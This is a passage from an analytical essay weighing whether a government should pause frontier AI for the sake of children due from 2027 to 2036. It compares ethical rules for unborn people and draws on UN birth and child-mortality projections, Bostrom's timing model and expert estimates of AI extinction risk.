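There are at least three ways to score the cells marked "never born". None has a standard name, so the labels below are new.

The loss rule counts an unfilled role as a life of zero length. Launching now gives the role 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. Pausing gives it about 1,303, nearly all from the 93 per cent chance of a successful launch. The rule therefore favours pausing by 183 years, and the delay would have to shorten the child's life by almost 200 years to reverse that.

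Under the harm rule, a policy can harm only those who come to exist, and their harm is the gap between the life they get and the best life their role might have had in any outcome. After an early launch, the child exists only if all goes well, so the expected harm is zero. After a pause, she has a 7 per cent chance of dying at five and missing 1,395 years, so the expected harm is about 97 years, and the rule therefore favours launching early.

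The state-by-state rule compares people only within the same state of the world. A role counts only in states where more than one option fills it and its occupant fares better under one of them than another. In the two states where an early launch fails, only the pause fills the role, so there is nothing to compare. In the remaining state, which has a probability of 0.8, both policies give the child 1,400 years, minus whatever she loses by waiting under the pause. If she loses the equivalent of two years, the expected loss is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 years, which weakly favours speed.

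The three rules differ on unfilled roles but not on existing people, who are alive in every state when the government decides. Under all three, a launch that kills existing people takes years of life from them. Lowering the risk from 20 to 7 per cent is therefore a reason to wait for their sake, which the government must weigh against what they would lose from the delay.

### Independent failures and a third option

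The assumption that research can only help may be too optimistic. A pause could also change which company or country launches first, and a less careful developer might fail where today's leader would have succeeded. In the extreme case, the outcomes of the two launches are independent, and the chance that an early launch would succeed and a late one fail is 5.6 per cent. In that state, launching now would have given the child 1,400 years, whereas the pause gives her five. On the state-by-state rule, the expected harm of pausing therefore rises from zero to 78 years. The other two rules give the same figures as before, because they depend only on how likely each launch is to fail.

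We can also add a "never launch" option, under which the child is certain to live an ordinary eighty years. The table shows the results without delay losses. In its last column, we again assume that late launches fail only in cases where early ones would have failed too.

| Rule | Research can only help | Independent failures | "Never launch" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss rule (expected years, more is better) | Now 1,120, pause 1,303 | Now 1,120, pause 1,303 | Now 1,120, pause 1,303, never 80 |
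| Harm rule (expected harm, less is better) | Now 0, pause 97 | Now 0, pause 97 | Now 0, pause 97, never 1,320 |
| State-by-state rule (expected harm, less is better) | Now 0, pause 0 | Now 0, pause 78 | Now 0, pause 5, never 1,228 |

Never launching does badly on every rule because it gives up such long lives. Yet including it as an option makes the pause look worse on the state-by-state rule. Where both launches would fail, the child could have lived to eighty without a launch, so her death at five now counts as a loss of 75 years. Launching now still counts as doing her no harm in that state because it prevents her from being born, even though she too could have lived to eighty if there were no launch.

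Many decision theorists would object to this because they accept the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not change how two others compare. Meacham's view violates this principle even in cases without risk. Meacham reports that the philosopher Melinda Roberts denies there is a violation, because an outcome chosen from three options is not the same outcome as one chosen from two. Meacham replies that the principle would then never apply to anything, and he prefers to give it up.

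A case that Thomas takes from Jacob Ross makes it harder to accept this dependence on the other options. An agent can leave Adam at a well-being of 10 and create nobody, raise Adam to 20 and create Eve at 20, or put Adam at −200 and create Eve at 100. On a harm-minimising view, the second option is better than either of the others alone. When all three are available, however, the second option does 80 units of harm, because Eve could have had 100. The first does only 10, so the view requires it instead. The third option, which nobody should take, has therefore ruled out the best one. Similarly, the availability of a reckless AI policy that would give the children marvellous lives but do terrible harm to their parents could make it seem better for the children not to be born.

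Thomas avoids this by comparing options two at a time, with a method borrowed from voting theory. An option is permissible unless another beats it along a path. One option beats another in this way when a chain of pairwise comparisons leads from the loser to the winner, each step supported by reasons of at least a certain strength, and no equally strong chain leads back. An option that wins every pairwise comparison is the only permissible choice, so he gets the right answer about Adam and Eve. With this method, adding "never launch" would not change the comparison between launching now and pausing, though it could affect which options are permissible if the comparisons formed a cycle.

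### Whether an unborn child can lose anything

The loss rule fits the way most people talk about extinction. A minister responsible for the children of the 2030s would surely want to know if a policy carried a one-in-five chance that almost none would be born. Mogensen writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think the billions of deaths are only part of what would make extinction so terrible.

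Even some contractualist views, which tie wrongness to what we can justify to others, may allow this thought. The contractualists Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick deny that the loss of possible future lives is part of what would make extinction wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) reply that nothing in contractualism prevents its supporters from giving weight to people who might never exist, so denying them weight needs a separate argument. This reply removes an obstacle to the loss rule, but it doesn't show that an unfilled role is a loss.

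If never being born counts as a loss to the child, we seem to have to give up neutrality about making happy people. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in population ethics*, asks what a chance of non-existence is worth to an individual. If not existing is worth zero, a good life is worth more than zero, and we have a reason to create it. Treating the child's never being born as a loss is therefore close to Parfit's position that coming to exist can benefit a person.

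A supporter of the loss rule might try to keep some neutrality by counting an unfilled role only if the policy left some chance of filling it. A couple who decide against children would then deprive nobody, while a government that gambled with the next generation would put real prospects at risk. Thomas has a case that counts against this compromise. In the first option, Adam and Eve both have 10. In the second, Adam has 10 and Eve never exists. In the third, Adam has 15, and Eve exists, also at 15, only if a tossed coin lands on its edge. The compromise permits the second option but forbids the third, which is better for Adam and gives Eve a tiny chance of existing, because her expected well-being there is close to zero. Applied to AI, the compromise also seems to make a tiny chance matter too much. It implies that a launch certain to kill everyone would deprive the unborn of nothing, while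 one with a one-in-a-billion chance of success would deprive each of them of about 1,300 years.

It is also unclear why the loss rule should stop at the end of the decade. If an empty role in 2035 is a loss, so is an empty role in 2135, and there could be vastly more of the later ones. Within the decade cohort, the loss rule gives the same expected years as the total view, and differs from it only in having a cut-off date. Worse forecasts after that date are no reason to think later children matter less, though they might lead an analyst to choose it.

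One could accept all this and still try to condemn extinction without positing a duty to create happy people, as the philosopher Jeff McMahan has. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) finds three of McMahan's points unassailable but argues that his explanation still lacks a fourth.

### A policy that leaves no victims

Unlike the loss rule, the harm rule preserves neutrality. Under the harm rule, a five-year-old who dies in a late failure is clearly a victim, but a child whom an early catastrophe prevents from existing never has a complaint.

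But the harm rule takes this idea much too far. Even if an early launch were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, the rule would count nothing against it on the children's behalf. Since the children exist only if the launch succeeds, a failure would harm none of them. The rule would still count the deaths of existing people against the launch.

Timing produces another odd result. A failed launch in year four, before the child is conceived, does her no harm. By year five, when she has just been born, the risk of a failed launch has fallen to about 12 per cent, but the expected harm to her is about 165 years. A defender could fairly say that treating the baby's death this way is no stranger than distinguishing between killing a baby and not having one, but that doesn't explain why the government should hurry to take the larger risk before she is conceived.

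The rule also has a consequence for ordinary parents that hardly anyone attracted to neutrality wants. Suppose a couple's child would have an even chance of living to 79 or to 80, and either life would be good. The child's expected lifespan is half a year short of the best possible, which the rule counts as a harm, while having no child does no harm. If the parents' own interests are evenly balanced, the rule requires them to stay childless.

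I think most defenders of neutrality would say that this uses the wrong standard of comparison. If both launches would fail, launching earlier would have prevented the five-year-old from being born, not given her 1,400 years of life. She may well complain that the government launched when she was five, but not that it should have launched before she was born.

### Comparing only what could have happened

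The state-by-state rule corrects this by counting a child's shortfall against a policy only if another available policy would have done better for somebody in her role, given how the world actually is. The early launch therefore gets no credit for avoiding a child's death if shortening the pause would not have led to a longer life.

The drawback is that the answer now depends on how likely it is that an early launch would succeed where a late one would fail, which nobody knows. Each percentage point of that probability adds about 14 years to the expected harm of pausing. Ordinary risk estimates don't include it, so two experts could agree that the risk is 20 per cent now and 7 per cent after ten years, and still disagree about whether a pause is slightly or much worse for the children. This problem doesn't arise for existing people when there are two options. They exist under both, so the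 years they lose in one state offset the years they gain in another.

The state-by-state rule is harder to accept when a life might be miserable. Thomas imagines that Eve, if created, will have a well-being of 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge. The rule gives her good lives no weight, because not creating her harms nobody, but counts her slightly bad life as a harm. The agent therefore must not create her, however small the chance of the bad life. The same applies to a large group in which nearly everyone is happy. If one child in a thousand born during a pause would have a life not worth living, then in states where an early launch would have prevented all thousand births, that child counts against the pause and the other 999 do not count in its favour.

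Critics have argued similarly that Meacham's view favours extinction. Meacham replies that our horror at extinction also reflects other things, such as the value of the species and the right to have children. He adds that a couple's decision not to have a child also affects others unpredictably, and might do as much harm as having one. This second reply works better for one couple than for a whole generation, because a launch that kills everyone leaves no later people to harm, whereas survival will almost certainly produce some wretched lives. Thomas thinks good lives should be able to offset bad ones, so that creating a mostly happy group is permissible, though not required.

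### Replacing chances with a crowd

To deal with uncertainty, Thomas proposes three principles about when we must treat two choices alike:

1. **Personwise Supervenience.** Treat two choices alike if they look the same from each person's point of view, with the same chances of getting one life under one option and another life under the other.
2. **Statewise Supervenience.** Within any state of the world, it matters how many people face each pair of fates but not who they are.
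3. **Scale Invariance.** Multiplying everyone by the same number changes nothing.

He proves that anyone who accepts all three can work out what to do in risky choices from their views about choices without risk. In effect, we can replace the chances facing one child with certain outcomes for a large group. Since nearly every child would exist under only one of the two policies, we can imagine a hundred roles for children to fill. After an early launch, 80 roles are filled by people who live 1,400 years and 20 are empty. After a pause, all 100 are filled, with 93 people living 1,400 years and 7 dying at five. It no longer matters whether early and late failures are correlated.

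This is a problem for anyone who combines a wide view with the state-by-state rule. Thomas describes a choice between two acts, one that creates Eve with a well-being of 1 if a coin lands heads, and one that creates her with a well-being of 10 if it lands tails. However the coin lands, only one of the acts creates her, so the state-by-state rule permits either. But suppose there are two possible children, Ann and Bea. The first act creates Ann on heads and Bea on tails, in either case with a well-being of 1. The second creates Bea on heads and Ann on tails, in either case with a well-being of 10. For each child, the choice has the same structure as Eve's. But in each state, the choice looks like Clare's, between two different children, one of whom would have a much better life. If Clare ought to wait, the second act seems required in the case of Ann and Bea, and on Thomas's principles it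 is then required in Eve's case too.

Someone who compares people by role can resist the last step. With Ann and Bea, either act always fills the role of the agent's child, whereas with Eve each act leaves it empty half the time. We can't see this difference if we consider one possible child at a time, as Personwise Supervenience requires. But this reply makes the role matter in a way that no individual's prospects can explain, which is a problem for anyone drawn to wide views because they are still about persons.

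Thomas develops a wide view in a hard and a soft version. On the hard version, creating happy people can't justify any overall loss to those who exist anyway, while on the soft version it can. To compare policies with different numbers of children, he averages over everyone who exists under only one of them. In the crowd example, he compares 80 lives of 1,303 years, the average after a pause, with the 80 lives of 1,400 years after an early launch. The total is about 7,800 years lower with the pause, or 78 years for each child due. The pause also produces 20 extra children, who together have about 26,000 years of good life. On the hard version these years count for nothing, so considering the children alone the government should launch now. On the soft version they offset the 7,800 years, and either policy is permissible.

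Thomas allows that someone could use Meacham's matching rule within his framework, which would change the answer. To minimize harm, that rule would match the 80 children who live 1,400 years under the pause with the 80 born after an early launch, and leave the seven who die at five without counterparts. The pause would then do no harm except through delay, which is again the state-by-state result. But those seven have the worst lives of anyone in the example, and it is hard to justify leaving them out in order to minimize harm. Thomas's averaging looks fairer, though it favors speed more strongly.

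In another of Thomas's cases, one act creates Eve with a well-being of 10 if a coin lands heads and doesn't create her if it lands tails, while a second act creates her with a well-being of 9 either way. Roberts thinks either act is permissible, and Thomas finds this plausible. The choice between an 80 per cent chance of existing and living 1,400 years and a certain existence averaging 1,303 years has a similar structure. Anyone who agrees with Roberts has a reason to prefer the soft version, because Thomas's principles link Eve's case to one in which adding happy people slightly lowers the well-being of someone who already exists. In a talk on his paper, however, Thomas says that the wide, hard view is probably the most popular type.

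### Extinction risk and the total view

On the total view, the direction is much clearer. Suppose that humanity's future would contain 10²⁰ people, the number Thomas uses for illustration. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20 to 7 per cent would then add about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ expected lives, more than a billion times the number of people alive today. The decade cohort's loss from waiting is trivial by comparison. In another talk, *The Multiverse and the Veil*, Thomas calls supporters of the total view "in a certain sense, fanatical" about extinction risk, since even a one-in-a-billion reduction could be worth ten times the well-being of everyone alive. He notes that they might try to avoid this by maximising total welfare only when there is no uncertainty. But his three principles, together with the total view in risk-free cases, imply maximising expected total welfare in risky ones.

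Thomas compares three options to see what his own views imply. The status quo probably leads to a great future, but has equal small chances of extinction and of a drab future, in which lives are on average barely worth living and some are bad. We could instead replace either the chance of extinction or the chance of a drab future with a further chance of a great one. Either change would make existing people worse off by the same amount. He sets the numbers so that, on the total view, either change is permissible and keeping the status quo is not.

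| View | Keep the status quo | Remove the extinction risk | Improve the drab future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Narrow, soft | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Narrow, hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Wide, soft | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Wide, hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |

Thomas was surprised that all four of his views reject the status quo. They do so because the bad lives in the drab future outweigh the loss to existing people. None of the four would require removing the extinction risk, and he doubts that any change to the numbers would alter that. If improving the drab future were not an option, both hard views would favour the status quo over preventing extinction at a loss to existing people.

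In Thomas's example, extinction means only that future people never exist, and preventing it is purely a burden on everyone now alive. A pause on AI differs because a failed launch would also kill existing people, so they have their own reason to make sacrifices for lower risk. On Thomas's wide, hard view, their total gain from a safer launch is weighed against the total loss to the children due, who would each lose 78 years to the pause, and the larger total decides. The government would therefore need to compare the number of children due in the decade with the eight billion people already alive.

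## How many children a pause would cover and what delay would cost them

If a government decides at the end of 2026, the decade cohort is the children due to be born from 2027 to 2036. As of October 2026, the newest official projections are in the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). StatisticsTimes' *world death and birth rate* (2025) lists the yearly figures. Projected births rise from 132.6 million in 2027 to 134.9 million in 2036 and total 1.337 billion over the ten years. Projected deaths over the same period total 696 million.

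World population in 2026 is 8.30 billion, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. The cohort, which includes about 100 million children already in the womb, equals 16 per cent of that number.

Remaining years of life count as well as the number of people, because children have more of their lives ahead of them. The table assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left, a round figure for a population with a median age a little over thirty, and that each child will live 73.8 years, the current life expectancy at birth. The last row uses the 1,400-year lifespan from the earlier example and leaves out everyone who dies before a launch in year ten.

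| What is counted | People alive now | Decade cohort | Cohort relative to people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 8.30 billion | 1.34 billion | 16% |
| Years of ordinary life to come | 8.30 × 40 = 332 billion | 1.337 × 73.8 = 99 billion | 30% |
| Years lived during a ten-year pause | about 80 billion | about 6.5 billion | 8% |
| Years lived after a successful launch in year ten | 7.65 × 1,400 = 10,700 billion | 1.29 × 1,400 = 1,800 billion | 17% |

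The children make up 14 per cent of the two groups combined, and have 23 per cent of the remaining life-years at ordinary lifespans. Their advantage in life-years disappears if a launch cures ageing, because a sixty-year-old and a six-year-old then have about the same time left. So the children have the most weight relative to adults if nobody ever launches, and little more than their 14 per cent share of people if a launch goes well.

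In *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) read the same UN projections as showing about 135 million births a year for the next two decades. The UN figures may be too high. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that world fertility may drop below replacement level in 2026, for the first time in history. According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on their paper, they expect population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, whereas the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If births ran 10 per cent below the UN figures all decade, the cohort would be 1.2 billion, or 14.5 per cent of the people now alive. The children would then count for slightly less, but they would be no harder to match, because the shortfall would occur with or without a pause.

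### Whether as many children would be born either way

Matching runs into difficulty only if the policies lead to different numbers of births. AI could affect how many children people have. People who lose their jobs, or expect to, may put off having a child. Some may settle for an AI companion instead of looking for a partner, and others may not want to bring a child into a world they think is about to end. But a pause keeps existing AI in use, so chatbots and much of today's automation would be there under both policies. People who dread superintelligence may also continue to dread it during a pause. The difference in births between the policies could therefore be much smaller than AI's total effect on births.

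It is unclear whether launching frontier AI would raise or lower births. In Robert Barro and Gary Becker's standard economic model of fertility, wealth encourages births because parents can afford more children, while high wages discourage them because parents give up more income when they take time to raise a child. A successful launch that made households rich and their labour nearly worthless would therefore raise births for both reasons. If households lost their wages and got no share of the new wealth, births might well fall. If couples mostly follow local custom about family size, neither change would affect births much within ten years.

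The claim of similar numbers looks weakest for a launch that goes very well. Many couples have children when they do because they will soon be too old. Medicine that kept people fertile for another fifty years would remove that deadline, and couples might wait. If they delayed having children by an average of one year over the decade, about 130 million births would move out of it. A strict matching rule would then leave 130 million roles unfilled, although the same number of children would be born in the end. That seems to be a fault in the strict rule rather than a loss to anybody, and an analyst could avoid it by allowing matches between children born a few years apart.

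The UN's low and high scenarios illustrate a large difference in fertility. In the low scenario, women have 0.25 fewer children each than in the middle one up to 2028, 0.4 fewer from 2029 to 2033 and 0.5 fewer after that. The high scenario adds the same amounts. Over the decade from 2027, the gap averages 0.4 children per woman, compared with a middle figure of about 2.2. Births would therefore be roughly 18 per cent below or above the middle scenario, giving about 1.1 billion or 1.6 billion children.

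Nater (2024), in *UN population scenarios*, calls both scenarios unrealistic because fertility would have to jump at once. Past shocks have usually been smaller. World births fell by about 5 per cent between 1957 and 1961, when China suffered the worst famine of the century, and then rose by 11 per cent in a single year. They fell by just under 3 per cent from 2019 to 2020. They also fell by 9 per cent from their 2012 peak, but that took until 2025.

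Even if choosing a pause did lower births by the full 18 per cent, more than four-fifths of the children born after an immediate launch would still have counterparts. On Meacham's view, those without counterparts would add no harm, and the comparison would cover about 1.1 billion pairs instead of 1.3 billion. The smaller number would reduce the children's weight relative to that of existing people, but it wouldn't change which policy is better for the children. The loss rule is far more sensitive to differences in numbers, as the figures for child deaths show.

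### How many would die before a later launch

Some children would die during a ten-year pause who would have lived without it. UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, including 2.3 million in their first month. UN IGME, the group of UN agencies that makes these estimates, reports another 2.1 million deaths among older children, adolescents and youth in *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026).

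For the table, we multiply the yearly deaths at each age by the number of birth years whose children could reach that age before the launch. Multiplying the yearly total by ten would overcount, because a child born in year eight cannot die at the age of four before a launch in year ten. Nearly every child in the cohort passes through the dangerous first month before the launch, but only those born early in the decade reach school age. We assume that death rates stay at their recent level and that a quarter of the deaths among older children and youth occur between five and nine.

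| Age at death | Deaths a year worldwide | Years of births exposed | Deaths in the cohort before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 2.3 million | 10 | 23 million |
| Rest of first year | about 1.1 million | 9.5 | 10.5 million |
| One to four | about 1.5 million | 7.5 | 11.3 million |
| Five to nine | about 0.5 million | 2.5 | 1.3 million |
| Total | | | about 46 million |

About 3.4 per cent of the cohort would die before the launch, half of them within a month of birth and nearly three-quarters before their first birthday. A five-year pause would cover 665 million children, of whom about 20 million would die before the launch.

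These deaths are very unevenly spread. INED's *All countries*, the French demographic institute's table of estimates for 2026, puts infant mortality at 41.9 deaths per 1,000 births in Africa, 19.7 in Asia and 3.2 in Europe. At 2026 rates, Africa would have about 475 million births over the decade and 20 million deaths before the age of one. Asia would have 650 million births and 13 million such deaths, and Europe 62 million births and 200,000 deaths. The first child born in Lagos in 2030 therefore has much more to lose from a delay than the first born in Lyon, if the medicine would reach both.

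About fourteen existing people would die during the pause for each child in the cohort who dies. Of the 696 million deaths projected for the decade, 46 million would be among children born during the pause and 650 million among people now alive, or nearly 8 per cent of the current population. The cohort is 16 per cent as large as that population but accounts for less than 7 per cent of the deaths, because most deaths come in old age.

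The loss rule treats a child who is never born much like one who dies at birth. A difference between the policies of 3.4 per cent in births, or less than 0.08 children per woman, would therefore count for as much as all 46 million child deaths in a ten-year pause. The fall in births from 2019 to 2020 was almost that large. Postponing births by one year would count for nearly three times as much as the deaths. Applying the loss rule therefore requires a much better forecast of how AI will affect births than anyone is likely to have. For the harm rule and the state-by-state rule, the numbers of births under the policies need only be roughly equal.

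### What the survivors would lose

How much a child loses by dying during the pause depends on the life a successful launch would have given them. If the launch would have allowed 1,400 years of life, a child with a 3.4 per cent chance of dying first loses about 48 years on average. If it would have brought better medicine but no cure for ageing, so that people still lived to about 74, the average loss is 2.5 years. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that a launch now would prevent all of these deaths from the first day.

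The 97 per cent of children who are still alive at the launch lose much less. Ageing barely affects a person's chance of dying before thirty, so a girl who gets longevity medicine at nine is hardly worse off than one who gets it at birth. Both can expect to live about 1,400 years after receiving it. Someone who is ninety when the pause begins will probably die before the launch, but a child born then would usually be in good health when the medicine arrived, even if the pause lasted thirty years.

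Children born during the pause would still spend part of their childhood in a poorer world, about five years on average. If life after a launch were twice as good as life during the pause, each year of the pause would be worth half a year afterwards, and the average child would lose the equivalent of 2.5 good years. A child born at the start would lose five, and one born at the end would lose almost nothing.

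Delay can also cause longer-lasting losses, such as when a child is left blind or brain-damaged by an illness that the new medicine would have prevented, or grows up without a mother who would otherwise have lived. How bad the disability is depends on whether later medicine can undo it. If a superintelligence could repair almost any damage to the body, the child would lose some years of health, but if it couldn't, an infection at age two might make a very long life much worse. A parent's death also harms the child, so an analyst who counts only the parent's lost years leaves out the child's grief.

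| Loss from a ten-year pause | Average per child if launch would allow 1,400 years | Average per child if people would still live to 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Death before the launch | up to 48 years | up to 2.5 years |
| Childhood in poorer conditions | about 2.5 years | about 2.5 years |
| Later access to longevity medicine, for those who survive | close to zero | none |
| Lasting disability or loss of a parent | not estimated | not estimated |

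When post-launch lives are very long, early death accounts for most of the loss from delay. The two-year loss in the example of the child due in year five was therefore much too small for a world with a cure for ageing. Even a loss of 48 years, though, is far below the almost 200 needed to reverse the loss rule's verdict in that example. On the state-by-state rule, pausing brought no gain to offset the delay, so the larger loss makes a weak reason for speed much stronger.

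### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks that losses like these are a strong reason not to slow down. He assumes that an AI capable of endangering everyone would almost certainly be capable of transforming medicine too. If a policy delayed that AI, people alive now would die of diseases it could have cured, and he counts those deaths as harms done by the policy. He gives priority to the billions alive today and to people who will soon exist. He rejects the total view because the enormous number of possible people in the far future would make everyone now living count for almost nothing.

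He admits that his case depends largely on the risk being low. He suggests that someone who puts the chance of extinction below about 15 per cent has a personal reason to want faster progress, and he agrees that a high enough chance would make delay rational.

Critics object to the word "harm", arguing that a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure has not harmed the patients who die, whereas a factory that gave them cancer has. Barnett answers that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, because the government would forcibly stop companies that wanted to go ahead. His comparison is partly apt, but a surgeon normally puts only a consenting patient at risk, while a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. The distinction between harming people and failing to help them affects whom to blame for a death more than how much the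 dead person has lost.

Including people "who will soon exist" complicates Barnett's argument. If a boy conceived in year two of a pause dies of malaria in year four, a narrow view cannot count his death against the pause. Barnett needs a wide view to include such children, and he must then also decide how to treat the roles that a failed launch would leave empty.

### How fast the benefits would arrive

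Barnett's conclusion also depends on cures coming quickly and reaching the people who are dying. A new drug usually spends six or seven years in human trials, much of it waiting to see whether patients stay well. A superintelligence might find a promising molecule within hours, but it could shorten a five-year follow-up only by predicting the result well enough for regulators to do without one, which may be possible. Companies brought Covid-19 vaccines into use within a year, when infections were common enough to give a quick answer and governments were in a hurry. Treatments for ageing would be harder to test that fast, because their main effect might take decades to appear.

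If treatments took five years after launch to reach children, deaths in the first five years would happen with or without the pause, and the pause would be responsible for deaths from year five to year fifteen. By the end of that period, everyone in the cohort would be past the most dangerous age, so the cohort's loss would fall from 46 million lives to around 35 million. Newborn babies would still be dying in years ten to fifteen, but they would belong to the next decade's cohort, which this calculation ignores.

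A bigger doubt is whether the treatments would reach poor countries. Combination therapy made HIV manageable in rich countries from 1996, but eight years later most of the Africans who needed it still did not have it. Most of the children in the table need better access to existing care more than a new discovery. UNICEF says that proven, low-cost measures and access to good health care could prevent most deaths under five. Arab News' *Around 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, says UN* (2026) lists malaria and complications of premature birth among the main causes. The yearly total had hardly changed since 2022, even before the aid cuts of 2025. UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026) reports that sixty countries, home to 42 per cent of the world's young children, risk missing the UN target for under-five deaths.

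This weakens the claim that a launch would save all 46 million, but doesn't refute it. Intelligence and money can help with delivery too. A superintelligence might design vaccines that need no refrigeration, or allow one nurse to do the work of ten, and it could make the world so rich that paying for every clinic in Africa would be easy. It would find it harder to deal with a civil war, or a government that doesn't want the clinics. A supporter of speed could reasonably expect many of these children to be saved within a few years of a successful launch, but has no good reason to assume all of them would be.

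A government that pauses frontier AI can reduce the loss this causes the children by preventing early deaths. It can pay for trained midwives, antibiotics and mosquito nets now, and researchers can keep using existing AI to look for new drugs. If such measures prevented a third of the deaths, about 15 million more of the cohort would live to see the launch. That would cut the average delay loss from early death by about 16 years per child in a world with a cure for ageing.

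## How exposed the children are to catastrophe

A child born during a pause could die in the launch that ends it, or of something else before then. Launch risk is the probability that launch kills everyone, and each person faces it once, whatever their age. Background risk, which includes malaria and car crashes as well as pandemics and nuclear war, builds up every year that the world goes without superintelligence. A pause that works lowers launch risk but exposes people to more years of background risk.

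Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, while the disease carries a small daily risk of death that adds up. In his simplest model, existing people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. Launching immediately therefore raises their life expectancy if (1 − launch risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means any risk below 97 per cent. For a newborn with 74 years ahead, the limit is about 95 per cent.

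These limits are so high because 1,400 years of life is such a large gain. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its regular panel of AI experts in the summer of 2026. According to its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. If a launch could add only those ten years, an American child should accept a risk of at most 1 − 85/95, or about 11 per cent. Anyone who shares this forecast can't also use Bostrom's limit, though superintelligence might do far more for medicine than the AI these experts had in mind.

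### Exposure over a lifetime

To find how likely someone is to meet a catastrophe during their life, we add up the yearly hazards they face:

lifetime exposure = 1 − exp(−sum of yearly hazards)

Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. For a newborn who would otherwise live 74 years, the yearly hazards sum to 0.074, which gives a lifetime exposure of 7.1 per cent. For a 60-year-old with 22 years left, they sum to 0.022, which gives an exposure of 2.2 per cent. Both face the same danger in any given year, but the newborn has over three times as many years in which a catastrophe could happen.

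This difference matters most if nobody ever launches. During a ten-year pause, both face about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a child born halfway through faces about half that risk after birth. The child's long life is therefore a reason to end the dangerous period eventually, but it has little bearing on whether to wait ten years.

Climate scientists already do such calculations for whole birth cohorts. In 2021 Wim Thiery and colleagues compared the heatwaves, floods and other extremes that people born in 2020 would live through with those for people born in 1960. In 2025 Luke Grant and colleagues estimated what share of each birth cohort would live through more extremes than almost anyone would have in a stable climate. Both teams needed to know a cohort's size, its location and how long its members would live, but not which children would be in it.

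### What experts and forecasters expect

Nobody can measure the risk of an event that has never happened, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people also mean different things by "doom". Some mean extinction, while others include outcomes that many people would survive.

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the survey asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the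 death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by its end. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a March 2026 figure from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts in late 2025, each rating risks they knew about | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
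| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, May to June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of people by 2100 | Median 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid |
| Metaculus | Users of the site, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 5%, of which 3 points from AI |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The 21.5 per cent estimate uses a threshold of a million deaths, or about one in 8,000 people, so it is weak evidence about the chance that everyone dies. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

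Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median answer to a version of the 2023 question was about 50 per cent. People who go to such an event are probably more worried than most. Individual experts disagree even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Field also found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, which may explain some of the disagreement but doesn't show which side is right.

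None of these figures is the launch risk. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance that AI kills everyone this century, and a 50 per cent chance that anyone launches superintelligence, implies a launch risk of 10 per cent. But the 2023 question includes futures in which people lose control of the world but go on living, so its answers are too high for this purpose. The 20 per cent in the example of the child due in year five is above most of the medians but well within the range of informed opinion.

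The forecasts also give a rough idea of background risk. If AI progress is slow, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributes about 30 per cent of global catastrophic risk to AI. Dividing the 2 per cent risk from AI by this share suggests a total risk of about 7 per cent by 2100, or 0.1 per cent a year, though the estimate is crude because both figures are medians. Most people would survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so each person's risk of dying would be lower.

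### How fast safety work lowers the risk

Nobody has measured how quickly safety work reduces launch risk. In the example, the risk falls by a tenth each year because a round number makes the arithmetic easy. Bostrom also assumes his rates. He reasonably guesses that progress will be rapid in the first weeks or months after researchers have the finished system to study, and then slower as they run out of easier problems.

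The closest thing to an estimate of what extra time would achieve comes from Saeri and colleagues, who asked experts to suppose that companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent, and for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend) it fell by 8 points to 9 per cent. If five years of steady work had produced those cuts, each risk would have fallen by 11 or 12 per cent a year. But the experts were comparing two versions of the same five years, not estimating the effect of more time. They may also have imagined quite different efforts.

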